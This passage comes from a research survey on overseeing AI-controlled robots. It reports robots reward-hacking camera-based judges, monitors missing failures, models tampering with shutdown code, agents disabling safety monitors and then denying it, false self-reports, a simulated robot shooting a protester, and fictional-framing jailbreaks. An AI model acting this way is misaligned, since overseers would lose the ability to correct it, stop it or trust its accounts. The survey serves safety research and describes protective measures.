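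*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller version of RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The paper's own judge, also called Robometer, learned from more than a million recordings, including many failures. It predicts progress and success, and it was also trained to pick the better of two recordings. On a real robot arm, training with Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward.

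### Opening the wrong drawer

Robometer had a similar weakness that is harder to notice. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it to train the controller of a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. If it didn't, and the arm had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out, the researchers counted a wrong-object failure. They determined these outcomes from the simulator's record of object positions, which the judge did not receive.

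Before training, the controller succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers trained five copies on Robometer's score and another five on the true opening of the middle drawer, with about 5,000 attempts per copy. They tested all ten on the same 512 random starting conditions. Training on Robometer's score raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the true result raised the success rate by 13.9 points, and its 1.6-point increase in opening the wrong drawer was too small to distinguish from no change.

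All five copies trained on Robometer got worse in this way, and so did three more in a repeat on another machine. Training on RoboReward 8B had much the same effect, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6 points. The starting controller, the task and the amount of training were the same each time, so the scoring must have caused the difference.

The researchers then ran the controllers on a physical arm in front of a matching cabinet, without any further training:

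| Controller | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Each row covers 120 trials, and the two trained rows each combine three separately trained copies with 40 trials per copy. The rates of wrong-object failures in those two rows differ by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the difference is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. Each copy trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 trials, compared with 3 to 5 for each copy trained on true completion.

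### Why the usual checks passed

Developers commonly check that a reward model scores successes above failures, and that the robot succeeds more often as training goes on. Robometer passed both checks. When Luo and colleagues compared randomly chosen successes and failures from the untrained controller, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. When they compared successes with only wrong-object failures, it did so 54% of the time, little better than guessing.

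The overall figure looks good because most failures were easy to recognise. Of the 424 failures, 352 had achieved very little, and Robometer ranked successes above those 91% of the time. The other 72 were wrong-object failures, or 17% of the total, so the average comes to

0.17 × 54% + 0.83 × 91% ≈ 85%.

The rise in success was also real, since the arm did get better at opening the middle drawer. But the share of failures that involved the wrong object rose from about 17% before training to 34% afterwards, which the success rate doesn't measure. This also explains how Lee and colleagues could find that accuracy on recordings predicts training results, since they measured how often the trained robot succeeded, not what it did when it failed.

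Robometer's scores reflected whether the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer the instruction meant. When the researchers rescored the same recordings with an instruction to open the top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. With an instruction to pick up a cup, every score fell close to zero. A person watching the video would have seen that the wrong drawer was open, unlike in the case of the grasping robot, where the video itself misled people.

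### Why good and bad behaviour grow together

Training of this kind usually rewards a high score and penalises the controller for moving far from its original behaviour. The best possible compromise between the two has a known form, in which the optimised controller weights each outcome by its starting frequency and its reward:

new share ∝ starting share × exp(reward/β).

The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. β is the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

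Suppose a robot starts with 70% obvious failures, 15% successes and 15% failures that look like successes. The judge gives the obvious failures 0.1 and everything else 0.7, and β is 0.5. Then

obvious failures: 0.70 × exp(0.1/0.5) = 0.70 × 1.22 ≈ 0.85

successes: 0.15 × exp(0.7/0.5) = 0.15 × 4.06 ≈ 0.61

misleading failures: 0.15 × exp(0.7/0.5) = 0.15 × 4.06 ≈ 0.61.

These add up to 2.07, and dividing by that total gives about 41%, 29% and 29%. Successes and misleading failures have both nearly doubled, while obvious failures have become less common. Under weak optimisation, misleading failures become more common if they score above the average, which is 0.28 here, even if they score lower than successes.

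In the drawer experiment, Robometer's average score was 0.32 for the untrained controller's attempts, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.64 for successes. In a second experiment with a different starting controller, the researchers compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. After training, 302 obvious failures had become successes and 189 had become wrong-object failures.

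Stronger optimisation can turn a small scoring error into a collapse in the success rate. If the misleading failures in the example score 0.8 instead of 0.7, success still rises to 28% when β is 0.5. But when β is 0.05, which means stronger optimisation, success falls to 12%, below where it started, and misleading failures make up the other 88%. Luo and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they limited training to choosing among 24 preset noise patterns that steered the arm. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A developer would notice such a collapse, so in this respect the problem is harder to notice when training is milder.

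The formula only approximates full training, because it adjusts how often existing behaviours occur and leaves out any new behaviour that training can create. For the drawer task, it predicted that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 points, and the actual rise averaged 10.2 points across all eight copies.

### A prediction made before training

The researchers also made predictions about a new task, because an explanation may fit known results only through hindsight. The arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The untrained controller mostly chose a cube by its position, whatever its colour, so each stack of the wrong cube replaced a stack of the right one. The outcome therefore depended on which of the two positions Robometer scored higher.

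Robometer favoured cubes from one position, whichever cube was there. The researchers predicted that the robot would stack the wrong cube more often if a nearly red decoy always stood in that position, but not if the cubes swapped places or if training mixed the nearly red decoy with a blue one that Robometer could easily tell apart. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first setup and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. Training on true success in the first setup also eliminated wrong stacks, so the task itself wasn't the cause.

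This is the best evidence in the paper that the explanation is correct. The same rule held in all nine of the main training studies, although the researchers made two of the predictions after the training. They propose using the rule as a routine check. A developer runs the untrained controller a few hundred times, sorts the outcomes by hand or from a simulator, and sees whether a known kind of failure scores higher than the behaviour it could replace. The check used 120 to 512 attempts, a small fraction of a training run. But somebody has to think of the failure in advance, and the check can't detect one that the untrained controller never produces.

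Nor does every flawed judge cause this problem. In the restricted experiments, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 20 training runs.

### Scoring a corrected picture

Luo and colleagues also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, moved every object the instruction did not name back to where it had started, and rendered the pictures again. Robometer then scored the new pictures. If the arm had opened only the upper drawer when told to open the middle one, the new pictures showed both drawers closed, so there was little progress to reward.

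In the stacking placement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, training on the re-rendered pictures eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the drawer task, it worked about as well as training on the true outcome. The physical arm then opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training. Its success rate was about the same after either kind of training.

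Two controls show that the improvement came from putting the objects back. Rendering the pictures a second time without moving anything did not help. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever another object had moved, ruined the training on the drawer task. In 85 of its 88 successes, the untrained controller had moved another drawer by more than a millimetre, so the rule withheld the reward for almost every successful attempt.

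This repair only works for training in simulation, because nobody can reset a real room this way before a camera records it. The repair also hides damage. If the arm knocked over an object that the instruction did not mention, the judge would see that object upright again. A developer who cared about such accidents would need a separate check for them.

### Robots that started from random movements

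The drawer controller had opened the wrong drawer before any training on a judge's score, and the training made this more common. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots could also learn to exploit a judge from scratch. The robots began with random movements and had no demonstrations to copy. The judge's score was their only reward, across 40 tasks in four simulation suites and on a real tabletop. For each task, the researchers compared true success with perceived success, the highest progress the judge reported.

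Robots trained with GPT-5 as the judge reached at least 50% true success on 7 of the 40 tasks, and those trained with Gemini did so on 5. In many of the other tasks, perceived success was high while true success stayed near zero. This is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

The researchers reviewed 100 attempts by hand to see what had gone wrong. The most common error for GPT-5, at 42%, was to report a success that the images contradicted. The figure for Gemini-3-Pro was 38%. The models sometimes assumed that the robot had lifted an object when the object had only disappeared from view, or that it had grasped an object when the gripper was only close to it. Training then favoured arrangements of the objects or the camera that produced these errors. A robot can cause such errors by moving a camera mounted on its wrist,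 which it could not do with a camera on the ceiling.

Robots trained with SOLE-R1, the judge that Schroeder and colleagues built, reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks. SOLE-R1 writes out what has changed since the previous moment before it estimates progress. Its training data included realistic failures, which the researchers made by inserting random actions into good demonstrations. In the hand review, only 9% of its errors were reports of success that hadn't happened. More often, it missed a brief event, such as the moment of contact, and gave the robot too little reward to learn from.

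In tests, removing the judge's written reasoning mainly made its scores less informative. Removing the realistic failures or the general training in spatial reasoning led robots to exploit the judge more. Resistance to exploitation therefore seems to depend more on what the judge was trained on than on whether it writes out its reasoning.

The hand review covered several judges, so each percentage is based on few attempts. SOLE-R1's developers also ran the comparison. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro are no longer the leading models, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. But Schroeder and colleagues warn that robots can exploit errors even in SOLE-R1 when conditions differ from its training. They recommend outside constraints and monitoring for physical robots.

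Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, report an especially clear failure. In a simulated nut-assembly task, the judge's reward kept rising during training, but the robot never once completed the task in five runs. The judge had often declared success as soon as the robot picked up the nut. Their remedy was to have a second model rewrite the judge's instruction and test each version on a few demonstrations. They selected versions almost entirely for avoiding false successes:

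score = share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted.

A judge that rejects everything gets 1.00 out of a possible 1.01 on this measure, and the search sometimes got stuck there. Such a judge is impossible to exploit but useless for training robots. Gumbsch and colleagues restarted the search several times to avoid this, and the improved instructions helped robots learn. Wording can matter a great deal for these judges. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that a reward model can give the same recording contradictory scores when somebody paraphrases the instruction.

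### No aim to deceive, and no attack on a sensor

None of these experiments gave a robot a reason to deceive anyone. Their designers wanted an open drawer or a lifted object. The reweighting formula needs only a starting frequency and a score, so it would apply equally to a machine with no representation of a camera or an overseer. Selection on a flawed measurement was enough to make the controller drift towards the wrong drawer. In the runs that used true completion, the same controller with the same amount of training did not drift that way.

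Robots can therefore learn to mislead a camera without the deliberate resistance that researchers test for in language models. But the tricks in these experiments were modest. No sensor produced a false reading, and the robots' movements were all close to ordinary ones, such as moving a gripper near an object or pulling on the neighbouring drawer.

It is also debatable whether the drawer robot misled a camera at all. It opened a drawer in plain view, and the software misjudged the result. The grasping robot comes closer to measurement tampering, because its gripper changed what the camera could show. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, since a better model could correct the first mistake from the same video, while correcting the second would require more information about the scene. It matters less at a site where no person watches the video, because no alarm sounds in either case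 if the software approves the result.

### Monitors inside and outside training

The same reweighting would apply to a safety monitor if developers used its alerts as a training signal. Suppose a warehouse robot enters a closed aisle on 10% of its trips, and the ceiling camera detects it on 8% and misses it on 2%. In training, a trip with an alert gets a reward of 0 and any other trip gets 1, with β at 0.25. Under the formula, detected entries fall to about 0.2% of trips, while undetected ones rise slightly to 2.2%. The robot does enter the aisle far less often, but the camera now catches only about 7% of entries, down from 80%, so the near-absence of alerts is very misleading.

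The obvious precaution is to keep the monitor's verdicts out of training. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, using a simulated arm that had to place a cube in a tray. They trained its controller only on attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successes. A vision-language model judged every attempt through a low camera at the front, but the researchers did not use its verdicts in training.

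The controller improved greatly, from 66.8% success without training to 97.0%. The failure of interest was a "hover", in which the arm still held the cube above the floor of the tray. Hovers fell from 15.9% of attempts to 1.8%, but the monitor approved 50% of the remaining ones, up from 31%. The share of attempts that ended in an undetected hover is the product of the two rates:

without training: 15.9% × 31% ≈ 5%

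after training: 1.8% × 50% ≈ 0.9%.

Training changed the robot's failures while the monitor stayed the same. It eliminated most cases in which the arm held the cube above the rim of the tray, where the gap under the cube was obvious. When the arm held the cube below the rim, the tray could hide the gap. In a separate test, the monitor approved 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. A monitor can therefore miss a larger share of a robot's remaining failures even when nothing has selected for behaviour that fools it.

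That result comes from one task, one judge and one camera position, and only 175 hovers remained after training. Part of it may be specific to the controller, which used the same height setting whether it released the cube or kept holding it, so learning to place the cube lower also lowered the failed attempts. Refitting the controller to all its own attempts, good and bad, had already raised the approval rate for hovers to 41%. Even so, Guan and colleagues are right that an overseer should test the monitor on the failures the current robot still makes, and report both the number and the share of those failures that go undetected.

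Adding another camera angle can help more than making the judge stricter. In related experiments where the judge selected the training data, Guan and colleagues also required it to approve each example from a second view. The final success rate was then between 93.8% and 97.4% in all eight set-ups, close to the 97.0% from training on the true outcomes. Raising the approval threshold for a single view helped in some set-ups, but in one it reduced success from 91.4% to 72.8% because the judge rejected too many good examples.

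A monitor outside training may also share the training judge's blind spots. Robometer, RoboReward and SOLE-R1 all started from versions of the same open model, Qwen3-VL. RoboReward 8B gave the untrained drawer controller's wrong-object failures the same average score as its successes, 0.95. A developer who trained with Robometer and then checked the result with RoboReward would probably have missed the wrong-drawer error. This would be a common-cause failure of two judges rather than two sensors.

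Using a newer or larger model as the monitor does not fully solve the problem. Guan and colleagues asked several recent models whether the gripper was still holding the cube and, separately, whether the task was complete. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the answer about the grip had little bearing on the answer about completion, even though an object still in the gripper cannot count as placed. It had much more influence for Claude Opus 5.5. The tests used still images and did not involve training robots against the models.

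Developers can also unintentionally bring a separate monitor back into training. Suppose 60% of training runs produce a robot that visibly misbehaves, 10% produce one that misbehaves without triggering the monitor, and 30% produce a good one. If the developers discard every robot that triggers an alarm and restart training from a new random start, 75% of the robots they keep will be good and 25% will misbehave undetected. Repeating the same test does not increase that 25%. But if they adjust the reward or the training data after each alarm until the alarms stop, they are training the robot against the monitor by hand.

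## Behaviour tests of AI models that control robots

Each controller in those experiments had learned a single task from a score. Some newer robots are instead controlled by a general-purpose AI model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, which receives an instruction and camera images, then sends commands or writes programs for the robot to run. Such a model was not trained for one particular task or place, and it may respond to a supervisor, a camera or a stop button in ways that its developers never saw. Behaviour tests put models in these situations and count how often they respond in each way. Most tests of interference with oversight involve only software, but one used a robot dog.

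### A patrol and a red button

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a 2026 demonstration in which a large language model controlled a physical robot dog and was assigned to patrol a room. The model received pictures from the robot's camera and sent back movement commands. A big red button in the room was labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", and pressing it would shut the robot down at its next action. In 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model saw a person press the button and acted to prevent the shutdown. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made interference less common but did not end it in simulation.

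Ten trials with a physical robot are too few to show whether a physical body makes a model more or less likely to interfere. The model interfered in 3 of them, which gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 65% for the true rate, and that range includes the rate found in simulation.

The model tampered with the program that the shutdown depended on. The button worked, the camera recorded the press accurately, and no sensor gave a false reading. The demonstration is therefore evidence that the model tends to resist oversight, but not that it can deceive a sensor. The model could interfere because the people who set up the test left the shutdown within reach of its software. A safety scanner that cuts power to the motors over dedicated wiring would have stopped the robot dog whatever the model did to the code.

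The model had to work out how the button press would affect the patrol, and it learned of the press only from its own camera. An overseer could easily deny the model time to react by placing the button out of the robot's view, or by having the button stop the robot at once instead of at its next action.

### Unfinished tasks or unclear instructions

The demonstration followed a much larger study in software. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that each model worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

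Instructions greatly changed these rates. When the user's message told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction was clearer, but only 2% when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models obeyed the instruction less often in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes, than in the user's message. This is a problem for robot makers, who would naturally put a safety rule in the system prompt. The highest rate of interference despite an explicit instruction was 97%, but this is the maximum over many models and wordings, so it is a poor guide to the typical rate.

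A reply from researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the models were confused about their priorities. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) reports a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions:

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| To allow shutdown if a warning appeared | 84% |
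| That shutdown came before the maths task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in the answers early or save them, so the 7% does not mean that the model sabotaged the other 93% of shutdowns. The clearer instructions also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs for each version. A one-week project published on the blog of BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, repeated part of this work on o4-mini. The model resisted in 15% of runs with Palisade Research's original wording, compared with 23% in the original study, and in none of 100 runs with Google DeepMind's wording.

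None of these zeros rules out rare failures. If a model resists with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no resistance in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that the result leaves plausible, which is roughly

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

That is about 0.3% for 1,000 runs and 3% for 100 runs. A fleet that received 1,000 stop commands a day could see up to three failures a day without contradicting the Google DeepMind result. The team also did not test Grok 4, the model that clear instructions had affected least.

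The two sides partly agree. The title of the larger study attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks, and Google DeepMind considers neither team's results strong evidence of a wish to survive. They disagree about the implications. Google DeepMind's researchers regard the behaviour as an accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended. In the discussion under their post, a critic objected that the model may have worked out that avoiding shutdown helps it finish its task, and merely gave more weight to the instruction. If so, adding an instruction fixes only one situation, and the same reasoning could reappear in situations the instructions don't cover. One of the researchers replied that a narrow version of this reasoning, about the task in hand, was enough to explain the results, and that nothing in them pointed to a general drive.

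The narrow version is already a problem for robot oversight. Models always complied when the shutdown came after the work, but people stop robots mainly during the work, because something has gone wrong, and some work, such as a patrol, never finishes. Unclear priorities are also normal on a working site, where one person sets the delivery schedule and another presses the stop button.

Thorstad gives further reasons not to read too much into the software study. The models did no harm by carrying on, the study used only one kind of task, and once the models had clear instructions, most of the remaining resistance came from one of the thirteen. The robot dog test partly addresses the objection about a single task, since patrolling a room is very different from arithmetic. But the same organisation ran both tests, and both created the same conflict between a task and a shutdown.

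### Software agents and their monitors

The newest evidence of AI models interfering with monitoring, as distinct from resisting shutdown, comes from agents that write code. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that a GPT-6.1 Sol agent had switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system, and that three days later a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed its monitor while copying code and then denied it. OpenAI did not yet know whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. It had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with the monitoring off.

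The first case shows how oversight can suffer as a side effect. The agent had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and alerts are messages. A robot could weaken its oversight in the same way if an ordinary instruction conflicted with keeping a camera working. The denial in the second case is harder to explain as a side effect. These cases can't be used to estimate how often such behaviour occurs, because the total number of jobs they came from is unknown.

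Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

Gemini 4 Argon also had the lowest rate in *SURVAIVAL*, a November comparison of 15 models by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026). In 142 scenarios, a simulated person gave an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, monitoring or a replacement. The agents showed what Zhang, Li and colleagues call self-preservation in 26.4% of nearly 7,000 episodes, from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This broad definition includes an agent that protests and then complies, or that hands the decision back to the person, which many supervisors would welcome. In about 18% of episodes, the agent also failed to do what the person needed.

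In one of the study's comparisons, agents had to label transcripts that would train a deception detector. They mislabelled deceptive transcripts in 21% of episodes when the detector would monitor the labelling agent itself, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. The task was the same, so the difference probably comes from whom the detector would monitor.

Zhang and colleagues also compared what agents wrote with what they did. In 35% of the self-preservation episodes, the agent wrote that it would take the required step but never did, and in another 9% it wrote that it had taken a step when it had not. This gives people overseeing robots a reason to check a reported stop or position against a sensor that the robot's software does not handle.

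### From helping people to running the robot

A tendency to resist matters less if the model can hardly operate the robot. In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four and gave each team a robot dog. Only one team could use Claude. Over a day, each team had to steer its dog to a beach ball with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program the team had written, and finally make the dog fetch the ball autonomously.

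The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and getting data from its camera and lidar. The other team gave up on the easiest connection method after reading wrong information online, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. But the team without Claude wrote its control program faster and worked out sooner how to track the robot's position. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects.

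Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball by itself. There was only one team with Claude and one without. Everyone on both teams used Claude every day, so losing it may have disoriented the second team more than it would other people. The experiment measured how much Claude helped people rather than what a model could do alone. Anthropic had checked beforehand that Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks without people, because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

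Within a year, the second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the tasks that did not need a hand-held controller. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three trials to do four tasks. In the first phase, the same four tasks took the team with Claude 181 minutes and the team without Claude 361 minutes.

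It still could not fetch the ball. The program it wrote moved the dog behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but with poor control. People using a controller did better after some practice, because they quickly noticed when the ball went off course and adjusted the next push. Ilie and colleagues think the models available then could probably have managed it with more time and supporting software.

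Reaction time is part of the difficulty. Suppose a model needs two seconds to look at a picture and choose the next command. In that time, a robot moving at one metre per second covers two metres, and a ceiling camera recording 30 frames a second takes 60 pictures. A model can get round the delay by writing a faster program to react for it, but then it has to foresee whatever might go wrong. A deception that depended on constant small corrections would be hard for such a system, whereas tampering with a shutdown program requires no quick reactions.

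Models that control drones show a similar gap between knowing how to do a task and doing it reliably. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested 15 models on finding and following a person in an office, a task split into five sub-tasks. People working with coding agents had set a baseline for each sub-task. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached the baseline at least once on four sub-tasks, but its average over ten simulated runs reached it on only three. The gap between a model's best run and its average run corresponded to about six months of progress, so a video of one successful run is weak evidence that a model is reliable. Claude Fable 5 followed a person more closely than the baseline program did, but it was poor at building a map of the office from video, and it flew the real drone at a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. The drones flew slowly and in only one office.

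*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* reports that small open models navigated well but often failed to follow the required protocol or to end the task properly. An overseer could easily mistake such a failure for resistance, since a resisting drone would also carry on when it should have finished.

Robots' clumsiness is a poor long-term safeguard, because by the end of 2026 models were doing more with robots than these tests required. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the past year Google's Argon taught a humanoid robot to play cornhole (a beanbag-throwing game) and Claude planned a route for a rover on Mars. It also reports that OpenAI's Astra handled objects better than leading models built specifically for robots.

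### False reports and harmful acts

Bhamidipaty and colleagues also tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written questions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written questions but did much worse when controlling the robot, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

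Another of their results is more relevant to oversight. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. The robot fooled no sensor here either, since the false information was in the model's own account, and a camera above the office door would have shown whether the robot went in. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the 62% does not estimate how often a robot at work would give a false account. But the result does show that a model that gives good written answers about honesty may be much less honest when it has to account for a robot's actions.

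Models can also harm people to complete a task, even when nobody asks them to. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), models controlled a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who blocked the warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs and continued the delivery. Three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, never shot anyone, although a rate of up to about 10% is still plausible after 30 runs of a scene with no shootings. The protester was an obstacle to an unfinished task, as the shutdown button was for the robot dog, so the newer models' improvement is also encouraging for oversight.

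In many cases the harmful intention comes from a person. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes research in which text prompts alone got AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things. The robots' models refused openly malicious commands but accepted some of them as part of a fictional story. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a benchmark that asked three AI systems to perform five dangerous tasks with real two-armed robots. The 300 trials produced 22 explicit refusals, and 20 of them came from one model refusing one task. If the trials were evenly divided, that model refused that task every time. The other 280 trials produced only two explicit refusals. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports that models went ahead with the dangerous tasks up to 97% of the time.

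A model can obey in this way without having any aim of its own, and an overseer who sees a robot break a rule can't tell from the movement whether the model or a person chose it. Barez concludes that robots need safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that the arms cannot enter. These layers would work whether the model or a person chose the movement.

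### An external camera as part of the test

None of these tests put a model-run robot in front of an external sensor that it could physically mislead. The robot dog had only its own camera, and the software agents had no sensors. The robots trained against camera-based judges learned to exploit a camera's view, but they had narrow controllers with no information about an overseer. These tests therefore don't show whether a general-purpose model would try to mislead a ceiling camera, or whether it would succeed.

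A safe test could use a slow, light robot, a harmless rule such as staying out of a marked square, and a task that sometimes tempts the robot to break the rule. The robot would carry no equipment for producing false signals, and nobody would suggest evasion to the model or train it on the results. A separate tracking system, hidden from both the model and the monitor, would record where the robot really went. Each run would then fall into one of four groups:

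- the robot kept the rule
- it broke the rule and the monitor raised an alarm
- it broke the rule outside the camera's view
- it broke the rule in view and the monitor wrongly cleared it

Only the last group could contain deception of a sensor, and much of it would be ordinary error, because monitors also miss robots that are not trying to hide. The useful quantity is the difference between two versions of the test:

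rise in misses = share of visible breaches missed when an alarm would end the task − share missed when an alarm has no effect.

The camera, the room and the rule would stay the same in both versions. A rise in misses would still not prove that the model meant to deceive anyone, because a robot's remaining failures can become harder to see even when nothing has selected for hiding them, as Guan and colleagues found with their simulated arm. The researchers would need to check whether the extra misses came from movements with no other use in the task, and whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the camera. They should also report the number of breaches in each version, since the robot might break the rule less often when an alarm has consequences.

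The test would need about 200 visible breaches in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 10% to 20% at the usual level of statistical significance. If the robot broke the rule in view on one run in ten, that would mean about 2,000 runs per version. Most would have to be simulated, with enough physical runs to check that the simulated camera and monitor made the same mistakes as the real ones.

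Some runs should give the robot an honest way to finish the task, such as taking a longer route or asking a person for permission. If misses rose only in runs without such an option, better task design might solve much of the problem. Other runs should vary the wording of the rule, because the dispute over shutdown showed how much wording alone can change the result.

The model may also detect that it is in a test. In the Google DeepMind experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in a third of its non-compliant runs. A large labelled button invites the same suspicion, more than an ordinary ceiling camera would. However, suspicion may not change the behaviour much. When Zhang and colleagues told agents they were being evaluated, self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%.

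## Case records of people and organisations defeating monitoring

Until somebody runs such a test, the best long-term evidence on evasion comes from records of monitoring humans. Inspectors, guards and regulators have spent decades using cameras and other instruments to watch people and organisations that had a reason to cheat. Their records are messier than experimental data, but they cover months and years, during which equipment breaks, staff get used to it and budgets run out.

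### Monitoring inside somebody else's building

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes by verifying what each country declares it has, a process called safeguards. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. That averages between two and three visits per location, so instruments have to cover most of the time between them. Slides that the American Nuclear Society published for a 2021 meeting put the totals at 1,563 surveillance cameras, 24,800 seals and 137 remotely monitored facilities.

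The inspected country controls the site's doors, electricity and lights, and its staff are there every day, while an inspector may be away for three months. The agency can't prevent people from reaching its equipment, so it designs the equipment to show afterwards whether anyone interfered. *Containment and Surveillance* (2008), a review of these techniques, says a device must work without failure for the inspector's whole absence and make any falsified data recognisable.

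A seal on a door or container is one example. The IAEA's metal seals have unique markings inside, which staff record before use and check when the seals come back, according to the agency's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*. A seal shows whether the door has stayed shut, but only once somebody examines it, and it won't keep a determined person out.

Cameras cover activities that a seal can't, such as refuelling a reactor, which can take weeks. Somebody could open the camera, so the IAEA puts it in a tamper-indicating enclosure, which shows signs of any entry. The agency also encrypts the data, then either receives them in real time or has inspectors review them on site. These measures protect the camera and its files but can't show whether the light entering the lens comes from the real scene, so inspectors still visit, count items and take samples.

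Myre and Eaton argue in *A Systems Approach to Tamper Protection* that designers should plan tamper protection early and for the whole system. A warehouse operator starts from a better position than the IAEA because it controls the building it monitors. The operator loses much of that advantage if the robot's maker also installs the cameras, runs the server and keeps the recordings.

### What Iran's missing cameras cost

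Iran is a well-documented example of an inspected party withdrawing its cooperation. In a 2015 agreement with six world powers, it accepted limits on its nuclear programme and additional monitoring. The monitoring included seals, cameras, sensors and daily inspections, according to CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026). The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran began to abandon its commitments in 2019 and stopped honouring them altogether in February 2021.

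For more than 15 months after that, the additional cameras kept recording, but the agency could not see the pictures. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) explains that agency staff serviced the monitoring equipment every three months while the data stayed in Iran under seal. The agency hoped to review the data if Iran returned to the agreement, which would preserve its "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of what had happened to the material and equipment.

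That record already had a gap. In June 2021, an incident damaged some of the agency's equipment and destroyed data at a workshop in Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran allowed replacement cameras in December, but the agency could not be certain that the workshop had produced nothing in the meantime.

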